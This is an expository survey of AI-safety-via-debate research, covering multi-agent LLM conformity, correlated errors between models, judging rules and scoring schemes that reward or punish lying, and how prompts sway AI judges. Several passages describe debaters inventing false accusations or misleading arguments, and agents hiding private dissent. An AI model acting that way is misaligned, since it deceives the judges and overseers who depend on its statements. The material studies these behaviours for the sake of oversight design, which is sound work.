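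The remaining possible causes are the optimiser and the scale of the test. Scale seems more likely, because a model that can't write a relevant subclaim gives any optimiser very little to reinforce. The larger versions don't rule out scale, since an 8-billion-parameter model is also small for this task. Kenton and colleagues trained a far more capable model with reinforcement learning and made clear progress, though in a simpler game.

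Guan and Hou propose a sequence of experiments that could separate the causes. They would start with subclaims that a program can check, so that the labels are reliable, and collect sensible breakdowns before any reinforcement learning. Then they would train the estimator alone until its probabilities were accurate, and freeze it while the prover learns. If that worked, they would train both together and test for obfuscated arguments. Their own experiment did not test for these, so it is still unknown whether trained debaters can learn to avoid obfuscation.

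## Agreement among language models in free discussion

In another kind of experiment, often called multi-agent debate, several language models answer a question, read one another's answers and reasoning, and answer again. After a few rounds, the experimenters usually take a majority vote. Unlike the debate game, these discussions have no zero-sum payoff and usually no judge, and nobody has trained the models towards an equilibrium. The experiments therefore show the habits that models bring to a debate, not how they would play after being trained to win. Conversely, *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for making AI agents' reasoning auditable, points out that the guarantees for formal debate don't extend to ordinary discussion among models.

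The habits still matter because training starts from them. If Bob hears Alice's answer before giving his own and tends to adopt it, they will seldom have the disagreements that are meant to teach them which answers hold up in debate.

### How often models give up a right answer

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, asked four models 2,500 multiple-choice questions, showed them answers from six invented peers, and asked again. In the baseline condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong answer.

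| Change of answer | Peers split | Peers unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong | 15.6% | 62.9% (all peers wrong) |
| Wrong to right | 32.7% | 51.5% (all peers right) |

Unanimous peers did more harm when they were wrong than good when they were right. The comparison is uneven, though, because the right answer already had the most votes in the baseline, so making the peers unanimously right was a smaller change than making them unanimously wrong. Qu and colleagues add that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, and that the peers gave no reasons for their answers.

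The averages also hide large differences between models. Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5% of its correct answers when all the peers were wrong, but it also accepted 98.2% of corrections. Gemma-2-9B gave up only 18.4% of its correct answers and accepted only 5% of corrections. Neither model was good at distinguishing mistaken peers from correct ones.

How often models give in to a group also depends on the form of the question. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports that, across 23 models, when everyone else in the group gave the same wrong answer, models abandoned 22.8% of their right answers to multiple-choice questions and 71.0% of their right answers when they had to recall a fact without options.

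Real discussions produce similar losses. In *SLMJury* (2026), when three copies of a small model disagreed, the others persuaded the correct one to change its answer in 35–40% of cases. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested ten groups of three drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and found more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right. On common-sense questions, discussion lowered the accuracy of all ten groups' votes by 0.8 to 8 percentage points, but on school mathematics, six of the ten groups improved.

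### Discussion compared with a simple vote

A group can be more accurate than its members without any discussion, because a majority vote cancels out some of their mistakes. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) therefore compared discussion among five copies of a model with a vote on their first answers. Across seven benchmarks, voting averaged 76.9% with Qwen2.5-7B, against 73.8% for the best form of discussion. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%. Discussion did better on some benchmarks, and much of the gap for Qwen came from arithmetic, where voting scored 99%.

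Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which agents share answers but not reasons. Each agent gives every possible answer a weight and picks one at random in proportion to the weights. It then adds 1 to the weight of each answer it hears, including its own. This resembles Pólya's urn, in which someone draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour.

Suppose three agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. After one round, their weights add up to 8:

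| Right answers heard | Chance | New chance of answering correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 = 75% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 = 50% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 = 37.5% |

Weighting each outcome by its chance gives an average of 60%, the same as before the discussion. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is called a *martingale*. The usual example is a gambler's wealth in a fair game. Some discussions move the models toward the correct answer and others move them toward a wrong one, and on average these effects cancel.

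Discussion slightly lowers the accuracy of a vote among the agents, from 64.8% on their first answers to 64.2% on their answers after the discussion. Each agent is as accurate as before on average, but the agents now tend to be wrong on the same questions, and a vote can't correct a mistake that most of them make.

The result depends on the assumption that a wrong answer influences agents as much as a right one. Choi and colleagues found that the average accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the model predicts. But if agents can recognise a sound argument, discussion should improve their accuracy.

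Discussion helped a great deal in Wu, Li and Li (2025), *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, where teams of three models solved puzzles about knights who always tell the truth, knaves who always lie and spies who may do either. On puzzles with four characters, team accuracy rose from 17% to 69%, and individual agents' accuracy rose from 35% to 77%. Anyone can check a proposed solution against the characters' statements, which probably gave right answers an advantage. The teams also went through each puzzle one character at a time, so some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning rather than from the exchange between models.

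Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, separated these effects by also having models reconsider their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing any others. They tested three models, using three copies of the same model in each discussion. The vote after three rounds of discussion was more accurate than the vote on first answers by 1.2 percentage points for two models and by 0.5 for the third, though the 0.5-point difference could be due to chance. But after discussion, all three copies agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than when they reconsidered alone.

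Discussion has an advantage over voting only if it can overturn a wrong majority. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) argues that this depends on whether outnumbered members who are right speak up. In Wu and colleagues' puzzles, agents in a correct majority ended up right more than 97% of the time. Agents in a wrong majority switched to the right answer in 34.4% of cases with the strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and in 3.6% with a weaker version of it.

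### Whether agreement attracts

Batra and colleagues let some discussions run for twelve rounds. By the end, few copies were still changing their answers, and 94–99% of the groups that had started in disagreement were unanimous, compared with about 36% when the copies reconsidered alone. A two-to-one split in a group of three is a small departure from unanimity, and discussion nearly always removed it, so agreement behaves like an attractor for these models.

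The models moved towards agreement much more than towards the truth. Groups that went from a two-to-one split to unanimity within three rounds settled on the majority's answer 73–83% of the time. If members had copied one another at random until they all agreed, they would have settled on it 67% of the time, so the majority had only a modest extra advantage.

To measure how much independent evidence remains in such a group, Batra and colleagues calculate its number of *effective voters*,

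$$n = \frac{3}{1 + 2\rho},$$

where ρ is the correlation between the copies' being right. Three copies that err independently count as three voters, and three that are always right or wrong together count as one. On questions that had started in disagreement, twelve rounds of discussion left 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters, while reconsidering alone left 1.70 to 2.10.

The models often seem to switch answers before writing any reasons. Batra and colleagues made each model choose an answer immediately after it had read the others' answers. Among responses where the model went on to change its answer, this early choice already matched the new answer in 49–65% of cases, compared with 13–35% when the model reconsidered alone. Where the early choice matched, the reasoning that followed probably justified the new answer rather than producing it.

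Discussion doesn't always move models toward agreement, though. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had newer models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, discuss 50 questions of political and social opinion. In 92–97% of comparisons, a model ended with the option it had started with. The instructions mostly changed how agreeable the models sounded. Models strongly agreed in 71–96% of their replies when told to seek common ground, but in only 10–19% when told to stress-test each other's positions. Models might be less stubborn on factual questions than these figures suggest, because proof can't settle questions of opinion and models that had agreed from the start had no reason to move.

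*The Consistency Illusion* (2026) reports a case where discussion reduced agreement. On one set of 500 questions, the share without a majority answer rose from 0.4% to 15.2% after a round of discussion.

Public agreement can also hide private dissent. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), 80% of the agents in a group privately opposed a policy, as instructed, but many supported it in the discussion. Afterwards, dissenting agents running on GPT-4o-mini estimated that 66% of the group opposed it, while those running on Kimi-K2.7, which conformed most, estimated about 42%. If debaters behave like this, a concession during a debate may not reflect the answer the debater would give alone.

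### Deference to other speakers

Models respond to who is speaking as well as to what is said, which is sensible if the speaker is described accurately. Batra and colleagues described a peer to three models as a professor or a member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. Track record influenced all three models more than status did, and a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description.

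Models can defer to a peer because of its title, without any evidence that the peer is reliable. Qu and colleagues gave some of their invented peers titles such as "team leader" and had them contradict the other peers. As the number of titled peers rose from one to five, models switched to the titled peers' answer about 30 percentage points more often when it was right and 28 points more often when it was wrong.

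Some of what looks like deference to a speaker also occurs when there is no speaker. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) reports that inserting a wrong answer into the prompt changed the model's answer 91.6% of the time when the wrong answer was attributed to no one, and 51.3% of the time when it was attributed to a named speaker. A debater might therefore shift towards its opponent's answer just from reading it, even if the opponent gives no argument.

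### Why copies of a model share mistakes

Two copies of a model have learned the same things, including the same misconceptions. Suppose a misconception affects 10% of questions, and on those questions the model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time. Two copies will both give that wrong answer on about 9% of all questions. If each copy made the same number of mistakes on random questions, both would be wrong on about 1%.

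Neither copy is likely to challenge the shared answer. Bob checks Alice's reasoning with the same knowledge that led him to the same conclusion, so her agreement looks like confirmation. The debate game would reward him for switching to a better answer if the judge would prefer it, but he has to think of one first. In this example, he gives a different answer only once in twenty attempts.

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) shows that models can agree without influencing one another. When models couldn't see the other members' messages, agreement collapsed among those in ordinary chat mode but barely fell among those that reasoned at length before answering. The latter may have remembered the solution to the classic version of the task, but they still agreed on a version with the same logic in a different form, though mostly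 on a wrong answer.

Different models also share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if each had picked a wrong option at random. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

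Goel, Strüber and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Accurate models agree often simply because they are often right, so the researchers subtract the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. With $c$ for the observed agreement and $e$ for the expected agreement, their measure is

$$\kappa = \frac{c - e}{1 - e}.$$

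A value of 0 means two models are no more alike than independent ones, and a value of 1 means they always agree with certainty. The average similarity between models from different developers rose with their ability.

Similarity between models could affect the judge as well as the debaters. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of the answers from a more accurate Llama model. A debater that spots its opponent's error may therefore face a judge that makes the same error.

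How much models' errors overlap depends on the subject. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), every model failed on 5.2% of problems from a mathematics benchmark, but on each of 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one of 52 models was right. Even when a model in the group has the right answer, the group may not choose it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

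### Small errors

None of these experiments starts a group with a shared answer that is off by a small, measured amount and tests whether discussion corrects it, and no published study appears to do so. Most of the experiments use multiple-choice questions. Those that ask for a number usually mark it only as right or wrong, so if the correct answer is 100, 104 is treated the same as 140.

The closest evidence comes from *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). The psychologist Solomon Asch studied how people yield to a group that agrees on a wrong answer. The paper grades alternatives as near, medium or far. Social pressure produced a significant shift on 38 of 60 questions with a near alternative, 28 of 60 with a medium one and none of 60 with a far one. All six models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, shifted towards near and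 medium alternatives, but the difference between near and medium wasn't significant.

*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) likewise finds that models give in to a user's wrong suggestion more often when they already consider that option plausible. This suggests that groups will reject gross errors more reliably than subtle ones. But a plausible option in a multiple-choice test may still be badly wrong, so neither result shows how a group would treat a small numerical error, such as 104 when the correct answer is 100.

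### Remedies

Asking models to disagree doesn't reliably help. In Qian's experiment, hostile instructions made models express more disagreement, but their answers rarely changed. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) reports that adding one dissenter, which greatly reduces conformity among people, could make models conform more. But according to Batra and colleagues, a 2026 study by Kumarappan and Mujoo found that a single correct dissenter made models conform much less. Whether the dissenter's answer is correct may matter more than the presence of dissent.

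Mixing different models has had uneven results. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), mixed teams did worse than the better of the two single-model teams in six of eight comparisons. On hard arithmetic, a team of Qwen and Llama models scored 33.7% after discussion, against 58.8% for Qwen alone. But Llama and Ministral together scored 62.0% on the same task, against 39.3% and 20.7% separately. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that most mixed groups scored between the best and worst single-model groups, and Wu and colleagues found a modest benefit from mixing models that were all strong.

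Batra and colleagues' results on effective voters show that models answer more independently when they can't see each other's answers, but hiding the answers can't remove a misconception that the models already share.

Qu and colleagues tried two common prompts. When peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, models switched from right to wrong 63.9% of the time without either prompt, 36.5% when asked to think step by step, and 41.2% when asked to reconsider at the end. Both prompts also made models less likely to accept a correction. When peers unanimously gave the right answer, models asked to reconsider switched from wrong to right 33.4% of the time, down from 52.7%. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* describes the same trade-off for the remedies it tested. Wynn and colleagues told models they would earn a payoff for each correct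 answer, but this didn't significantly reduce changes from right to wrong.

Choi and colleagues changed the procedure instead. In one version, an agent kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In another, it adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. After five rounds among agents that all saw one another's answers, these rules raised average accuracy from 70.8% to 75.2% and 75.8%, still below the 76.9% from voting without discussion. An impractical version that kept every right answer reached 82.9%, which shows how much accuracy the group lost by abandoning right answers.

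Requiring a reason may help agents avoid empty agreement. In another version of the experiment in *The Consistency Illusion*, agents had to give a named ground for each claim. The share of questions without a majority was 0.6% before the discussion and 0.4% after it, whereas it had risen in ordinary discussion. Another option is to require more than unanimity before ending a discussion. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) reports that when discussions of engineering questions stopped at the first unanimous answer, 17.4% of those answers were wrong. A calibrated statistical rule, which stopped a discussion only when one plausible answer remained, settled fewer questions but was more accurate on those it settled.

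Training models to handle discussion has also improved their accuracy. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), it raised average accuracy after discussion in mixed teams from 52.4% to as much as 56.9%. The benchmarks had known answers, so it is unclear whether models would learn the same skill from a judge's verdicts.

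## How the judge's instructions change the best way to play

Prompts can change how models talk, but the payoff matters more in a debate game. Bob's attacks on correct solutions showed this in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues. Designers therefore influence play mostly through the judge's rule for awarding wins.

The judging rule must make honesty win when both debaters play perfectly. When they don't, a debater who argues slightly better than before must win slightly more often, or training has nothing to reinforce. A person must also be able to follow the rule, both with unskilled debaters early in training and with skilled ones at the end. The PSPACE theorem covers only perfect play. Knowing what near-optimal debates look like helps with imperfect play, because designers can see which mistakes debaters will still make and therefore which improvements a judge needs to notice.

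### Why "the most useful true thing" is not enough

Suppose a judge can add only two numbers, and the debate is about the sum of a list of a thousand numbers. Alice and Bob could settle it by repeatedly halving the list, as with the primes. But the judge can't check a claim about the sum of half the list, and the sample instruction from 2018, to pick whoever "said the most useful true thing," doesn't cover such claims.

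The debaters have almost no reason to learn halving early in training if the judge takes the natural approach of hearing both sides and picking the answer that seems more likely. At that stage both debaters say false things all the time, so the judge has no reason to believe what either says about the two halves. If Bob catches Alice in a lie, that doesn't show that his own total is right, so he may get no reward for it. Late in training, once Alice is nearly always right, a judge who knows this will side with her whatever Bob says, so Bob gains nothing by checking her.

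Stricter rules fail in other ways. If the judge accepts every claim that goes unanswered, the last speaker can win by making a new claim. If the first debater to say something recognisably false loses, the safest strategy is to say very little. For example, Alice can state a total, refuse to split it, and wait for Bob to make a mistake when he splits his.

A better instruction tells the judge to consider how much of the debate is left. When no statements remain, the judge relies on their own knowledge. When some remain and nobody challenges a claim, the judge assumes that the debater could have defended it in the time left. If someone challenges it, the debate moves to that claim, and whoever wins that dispute wins the debate. Alice now has a reason to split her total, because an explained total that nobody challenges beats an unexplained one. Bob has a reason to challenge a false half, because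 the dispute will end at two numbers that the judge can add.

The challenge has to target something Alice said. In the comments on his essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski imagines a debater who avoids this. His opponent argues that 2 + 2 is 4 and breaks the sum into three simple steps. The debater says that 2 + 3 is 6, so 2 + 2 must be 5. When asked which of the three steps is wrong, he says that he doesn't know, but that his own argument proves one of them must be. If the debate then follows his argument, he can keep breaking it down in the same way and never reach the contradiction. Rohin Shah, who was arguing with Demski, preferred rules that make each debater attack the other's claims.

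Even with that fix, much still depends on what the judge assumes about unchallenged claims. Demski doesn't want judges to have to pretend that debaters are honest while training still leaves them mostly dishonest. Later in training, silence shows only that neither debater expects to gain much from a challenge, so the judge may treat a false claim as established. How large an error can go unchallenged depends on how much the judge rewards a debater for exposing it.

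### What each rule rewards

Irving and colleagues want one refuted point to be enough to lose a debate. Under that rule, debaters do best by making few claims and being sure of each. But an honest debater that makes twenty claims and gets 2% of its claims wrong by accident has a 33% chance of making at least one error, so an opponent who finds every error will beat a right answer a third of the time. The obvious fix is to count a refuted point only if the answer depends on it, and to let the debaters argue about whether it does.

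Kenton and colleagues gave their judge nearly the opposite instruction, to rule on whether Alice's final answer was correct, however bad her reasoning. This protects right answers from quibbles but makes judging much harder. When Bob exposes a flaw in the reasoning, the answer may still be right, so the judge has to solve the problem instead of just confirming the flaw. The researchers accept that this gives up some of debate's theoretical advantage.

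The rule that a debater who changes position loses holds debaters to their opening answers, but it also gives a debater who discovers its own mistake a reason to keep defending it. Irving and colleagues describe a variant in which a fresh pair of agents makes each pair of statements and the judge scores every pair separately. The agent speaking at step seven then has no stake in a lie told at step two. However, the judge must score single statements in the middle of a debate, which is difficult in the same way that an amateur can tell who won a game of Go but usually can't say which moves were mistakes.

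*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) uses a milder version, with written criteria under which shifting an argument damages credibility. The criteria also treat any unanswered argument as conceded, which restores the incentive to pile up arguments. The one-refuted-point rule is meant to remove that incentive.

When Alice and Bob agree on an answer, the most relevant rule is to punish misleading statements, because exposing one is among the few ways left for either of them to win. The obvious way to abuse this rule is to make false accusations. Every short statement leaves something out, so Bob can call any of them misleading, and Kenton and colleagues' critic did make up such accusations when it faced a weak judge. It would probably help to require the accuser to name the false conclusion the judge was about to draw, since the other side can dispute that.

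Requiring debaters to state their confidence in each point encourages them to hedge. A cautious debater could put everything at 60% and leave nothing to attack. Judges can discourage this by treating a hedged claim as weaker support for the answer. But rewarding accurate confidence does nothing to encourage argument. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) trained models in a discussion without a judge, with a reward weight of 10 for correct answers and 3 for confidence. The models stopped responding to one another and wrote only a final answer, until the researchers added a rule to make them engage.

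If the judge's instructions reward justified pleas of ignorance, they must also set how much a plea is worth. Suppose an accepted plea counts as a draw, worth half a win. If Alice's best answer would win 30% of the time, and she can persuade the judge to accept a plea two times out of three, pleading earns her an average of 0.33 wins and answering earns her 0.30. She therefore pleads ignorance whether or not the question is too hard. A smaller reward would stop her, but it would also discourage debaters who are right to plead. Kenton and colleagues report that preliminary runs that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic, though they give few details.

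### Two nearly correct answers

The remaining choice, which the 2018 paper singles out for near-optimal play, is how much weight the judge should give to exposing a flaw relative to giving a better answer. In an invented debate, the question is how many half-metre square tiles will cover the floor of a room that measures 8 metres by 6 and contains a pillar one metre square. The whole floor would take 16 × 12 = 192 tiles, and the pillar takes up the space of 4, so the right answer is 188.

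Alice forgets the pillar and answers 192. Bob thinks the pillar replaces two tiles and answers 190. Alice speaks first and points out that a one-metre square holds four half-metre tiles, so Bob is wrong. Bob replies that in that case his answer is off by two and hers by four.

Alice wins if the first debater shown to be wrong loses, even though her answer is worse, while Bob wins if the closer answer wins. The two rules still have the same equilibrium, because 188 beats every other answer under both. They differ in their results for debaters who haven't yet reached 188. The table shows how often a debater wins after improving its answer while its opponent's answer stays the same. In these debates, the speaking order is random, someone always exposes a wrong answer, and the judge of closeness is as imprecise as in the earlier example with an estimate of 104.

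| Change of answer | Exposed flaw loses | Closer answer tends to win |
|---|---|---|
| 192 to 190 | 50% | 52.5% |
| 190 to 188 | 100% | 52.5% |
| 192 to 188 | 100% | 55% |

With the closeness rule, two debaters that both say 192 are in a 0.05-equilibrium, so near-optimal play can leave them there. With the flaw rule, near-optimal play can't leave both debaters at the same wrong answer, because either one would always win by switching to the correct answer, 188. But the flaw rule doesn't reward moving from 192 to 190, so a debater that can't yet find the exact answer gets no signal that it is getting closer.

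The designers could combine the two rules. If exactly one answer survives attack, it wins. Otherwise, the closer answer wins. Debaters then gain something from each step towards 188, and gain much more from the last step. This works for the tiles because an exactly right answer exists. For a forecast or an estimate, an opponent can find something wrong with any answer, so the combined rule is no better than the closeness rule.

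### Win-or-lose verdicts and graded scores

A graded score changes a losing debater's incentive to gamble. Suppose the judge gives Alice a score between −1 and 1, and Bob the negative of that score. If Alice keeps arguing soberly, she will score −0.2. If she instead tries a misleading argument, she has a 30% chance of scoring 0.5 and a 70% chance of scoring −0.8.

If any positive score counts as a win, the gamble raises her chance of winning from zero to 30%. If the score itself is the payoff, the gamble lowers her average from −0.2 to −0.41, so she should stay sober. Irving and colleagues suggest graded scores for this reason, though they note that the judge has to supply more information and that it is unclear how to ask people for them. Graded scores would discourage useful gambles as well as misleading ones.

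Unlike a graded score, the share of several votes, which Kenton and colleagues use with eight votes per debate, leaves the incentive to gamble unchanged. If the judge would side with Alice 30% of the time, her average reward is 0.3 whether the judge votes once or eight times. The extra votes do make the reward less noisy, which helps training. The share also measures how sure the judge is, not how much better one answer is. If the judge can see that Bob's answer of 190 is slightly better than Alice's 192, Bob gets all eight votes.

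That last property can be useful. If the judge scores in proportion to quality, the final small improvement adds very little to a debater's score, so near-optimal debaters may not bother with it, whereas it is fully rewarded when a discerning judge votes instead. Designers who want both to discourage gambling and to get the last error fixed may have to compromise.

### Paying for refutations and charging for lies

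*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes a different kind of score, which accumulates during the debate. After each statement is made, the judge evaluates it as though nobody will refute it. A debater who appears to have refuted the previous statement gains 1 point, and the other debater loses 2. A debater who concedes loses no points. The debate may end at random after any turn.

In Demski's example, a person has found $100 and asks what to do with it. One AI recommends buying a kitten. The other objects that the person might have to move to a flat where pets aren't allowed, and recommends taking doughnuts to work. The judge is convinced, so the scores stand at −2 and +1. The first AI answers that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts. The judge is convinced again, which brings both scores to −1, and the second AI concedes.

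The argument for honesty rests on an assumption that every bad argument has a convincing explanation of what is wrong with it. Suppose a debater has run out of honest things to say and is thinking of lying. The debate ends after each turn with probability $p$, and if it goes on, the opponent refutes the lie and then stops. With equal stakes of 1 point, the lie is worth

$$1 - (1-p) = p,$$

which is more than the zero from conceding, so lying pays. With a penalty of 2, it is worth

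$$1 - 2(1-p) = 2p - 1,$$

which is negative as long as $p$ is below one half. At $p$ = 0.1, the average payoff from lying falls from 0.1 to −0.8. Past points are gone whatever happens next, so a debater who has already been caught lying has the same reason to stop as one who hasn't. If both debaters are honest, then, neither gains by lying.

Demski sees two benefits for training. Each statement's reward depends only on that statement and the next, so feedback comes sooner. Neither debater is supposed to lie, so if developers could detect lies inside a model, they could penalise them without ruining the game. In ordinary debate, by contrast, he assumes the second debater has to find a plausible lie. This contrast is weaker under the 2018 rules, which allow both debaters to give the true answer.

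Shah objected in the comments that a zero-sum game would work just as well. If honest arguments eventually reach a point that has no convincing dishonest reply, the honest side gets the last word and wins, even if the other side never concedes. Demski was worried about the case where a liar can always find another convincing reply, so that victory depends on who speaks last. Shah answered that no scoring rule can favor honesty in that case, because if every statement, true or false, has a reply that convinces the judge, the game gives the players no way to distinguish true statements from false ones.

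He also pointed out that the heavier penalty, which stops a debater from lying to save a lost debate, can protect liars when the judge is gullible. Suppose Alice opens with a lie and Bob could refute it, but she would probably respond with another convincing lie. If the chance of that is $r$, refuting her is worth $1 - 2r$ to Bob, so he should concede whenever $r$ is above one half. With equal stakes, refuting her is worth $1 - r$, so he should always do it.

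Demski largely backed down. He added a note to the essay saying that it provides little argument for scoring that isn't zero-sum, and wrote that the benefit needs "some pretty weird assumptions" under which debate looks doomed anyway. He still hoped that convincing lies, even if they always exist, might be harder to find during training than honest refutations. But he admits that debaters who can't find convincing lies can't keep lying forever either, so the heavier penalty would rarely be needed. Shah seems to have the stronger argument here. The scheme also makes debates between honest players very short, since they concede at once, so they get little practice at refuting lies.

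### Rules that minimise a listener's mistakes

In *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein calculate the best rule for judging a very small debate. A listener must choose between two actions. Five facts bear on the choice, each equally likely to favour either action, and the right action is the one that most of them favour. Two debaters know all five facts, and each argues for a different action. The first reveals a fact that favours his action, and the second replies with one that favours hers. They can't lie. Before the debate, the listener fixes a *persuasion rule*, which determines the replies that defeat each opening.

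There are 32 possible combinations of facts. In 30 of them, each debater has a supporting fact to reveal, so a listener who only counted the revealed facts would see one on each side and have to toss a coin. On average, that listener would be wrong in 15 of the 32 cases.

The listener can do much better by also drawing conclusions from what a debater fails to say. Number the facts and let a reply win only if it is the next fact along, with fact 5 as an opening that always loses. The first debater can then win with fact 1 only if fact 2 favours him too, so each win reveals two facts for the price of one. This rule makes 5 mistakes. The best possible rules make 3, and this is one of them:

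| First debater opens with | Second debater wins by replying with |
|---|---|
| Fact 1 | Fact 2 |
| Fact 2 | Fact 3 or 5 |
| Fact 3 | Fact 4 |
| Fact 4 | Fact 2 or 5 |
| Fact 5 | Fact 1 or 4 |

If the first debater wins by opening with fact 2, facts 3 and 5 must also favour him, which gives him a majority. The rule gives the wrong result when only facts 1 and 2, or only facts 3 and 4, favour him, because he wins without a majority. It also gives the wrong result when only facts 1, 3 and 5 favour him, because he loses despite having a majority.

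With this rule, the strength of a point depends on when someone makes it. Neither fact 1 nor fact 3 answers the other, so whoever opens wins. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule has a pair like this. People seem to judge in a similar way. The researchers asked students how to answer a friend who praises a band and singles out the player on the far left. About 66% thought it more persuasive to criticise the player next to him than the one fourth from the left. Criticising someone further away sounds like an admission that the players in between are good.

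These figures assume perfect play, and the advantage of the best rule depends on it. If the first debater instead picks at random among the facts that favour him, while the second still replies as well as possible, the judge makes 10 mistakes on average under the best rule, up from 3, and 10.2 under the next-fact-along rule, up from 5. The gap between the rules shrinks from 2 mistakes to 0.2 because one debater doesn't know how to use the better one. For debaters still in training, a designer might as well choose the rule that is easier to learn.

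It would also be easier to state. Glazer and Rubinstein note that their optimal rule has no natural description in words. If the five facts concern people standing in a line, the best rule that mentions only whether they are neighbours makes 5 mistakes. If the facts concern three men and two women, the best rule that mentions only sex makes 7. The best rule that mentions only who ranks above whom makes 10. Human judges need instructions in words, so designers may have to give up some accuracy. Designers could instead let an AI judge learn its own standards from questions with known answers, as Anthropic did, but then nobody can read the rule and look for its weak points.

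Nobody has found optimal persuasion rules for anything like a natural-language debate. AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a list of research problems, includes the questions of when debate fails if AI systems choose strategically what to reveal and whether restricting the form of a message could make a misaligned system reveal more.

### Changing what AI judges are told

Recent experiments that vary the judge's prompt mostly do so after the debaters have finished, so they measure how the instructions change verdicts but not how debaters would learn to play under them.

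*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) has the most detailed comparison of judge instructions. One model writes a program, a critic agrees or disagrees that it is correct, and a weaker model judges. The judge's original prompt told it to work through an example, treat the programmer's defence as biased, demand a concrete failing input before calling a program wrong, and lean towards "correct" when in doubt.

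The researchers noticed that the judge sometimes overruled two debaters who agreed. In these cases, it first accepted their verdict that a program was correct, but after the rebuttals it invented a counterexample, often with arithmetic mistakes, and reversed its decision. The researchers therefore removed the four clauses and had the judge read the same transcripts again. Each score below is the average of how well the judge identifies correct programs and how well it identifies wrong ones, and a perfect score is 1.

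| Judge | Format | Original prompt | Simpler prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Consultancy | 0.692 | 0.774 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Debate | 0.833 | 0.847 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Consultancy | 0.777 | 0.753 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Debate | 0.787 | 0.732 |

For the Qwen judge, the simpler prompt barely affected debate but helped consultancy a lot. Debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14 points to 7, so about half of it had come from a prompt that made the judge discount a lone speaker's arguments too heavily. With a larger Qwen judge, the prompt hardly mattered. With gpt-oss, the simpler prompt made debate verdicts worse, partly because the judge more often failed to give its verdict in a readable format. An instruction that improves one judge can evidently harm another, so designers need to test each combination of judge and prompt.

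Writing the standard down before seeing the answers may help a judge apply it consistently. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that AI judges changed their criteria from one pair of answers to the next, even for the same question. The judges became much more consistent when they first wrote a rubric for the question and then applied it to every pair. A consistent judge can still be wrong, though, and these judges compared answers without a debate.

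Hints about who is right are riskier. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), AI judges could check an agent's work for themselves, but one plain sentence in the prompt suggesting a verdict still overturned many of their correct verdicts. This happened with every judge and on all five datasets. The commercial models most often gathered the right evidence, stated the right conclusion, and then overrode it to match the hint. A judge told that the first debater is usually right might do the same, so a burden of proof that sounds sensible could protect a wrong answer.

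The judge's starting belief can have a similar effect. With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, Carro and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between debate and consultancy, with or without an added system prompt. With the prompt, debate helped the judge when its starting belief was right and hurt it when that belief was wrong, and these effects offset each other in the average.

There is less evidence about instructions for human judges. Irving and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Kahan in which people scored higher on science tests when instructed to answer based on what is known instead of what they believed. Nobody appears to have compared the candidate rules above in tests with human judges.

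Instructions can also fail because the standard they refer to is faulty. In an earlier experiment by Elasky and colleagues, the judge accepted 90% of wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when it saw only the program. They traced this to the tasks, 57% of which had unclear specifications or bad tests. Under one task's specification, a range of dates included both its first and last day, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge accepted them. The test marked these programs wrong, so debaters trained on it would have learned to agree on nine.
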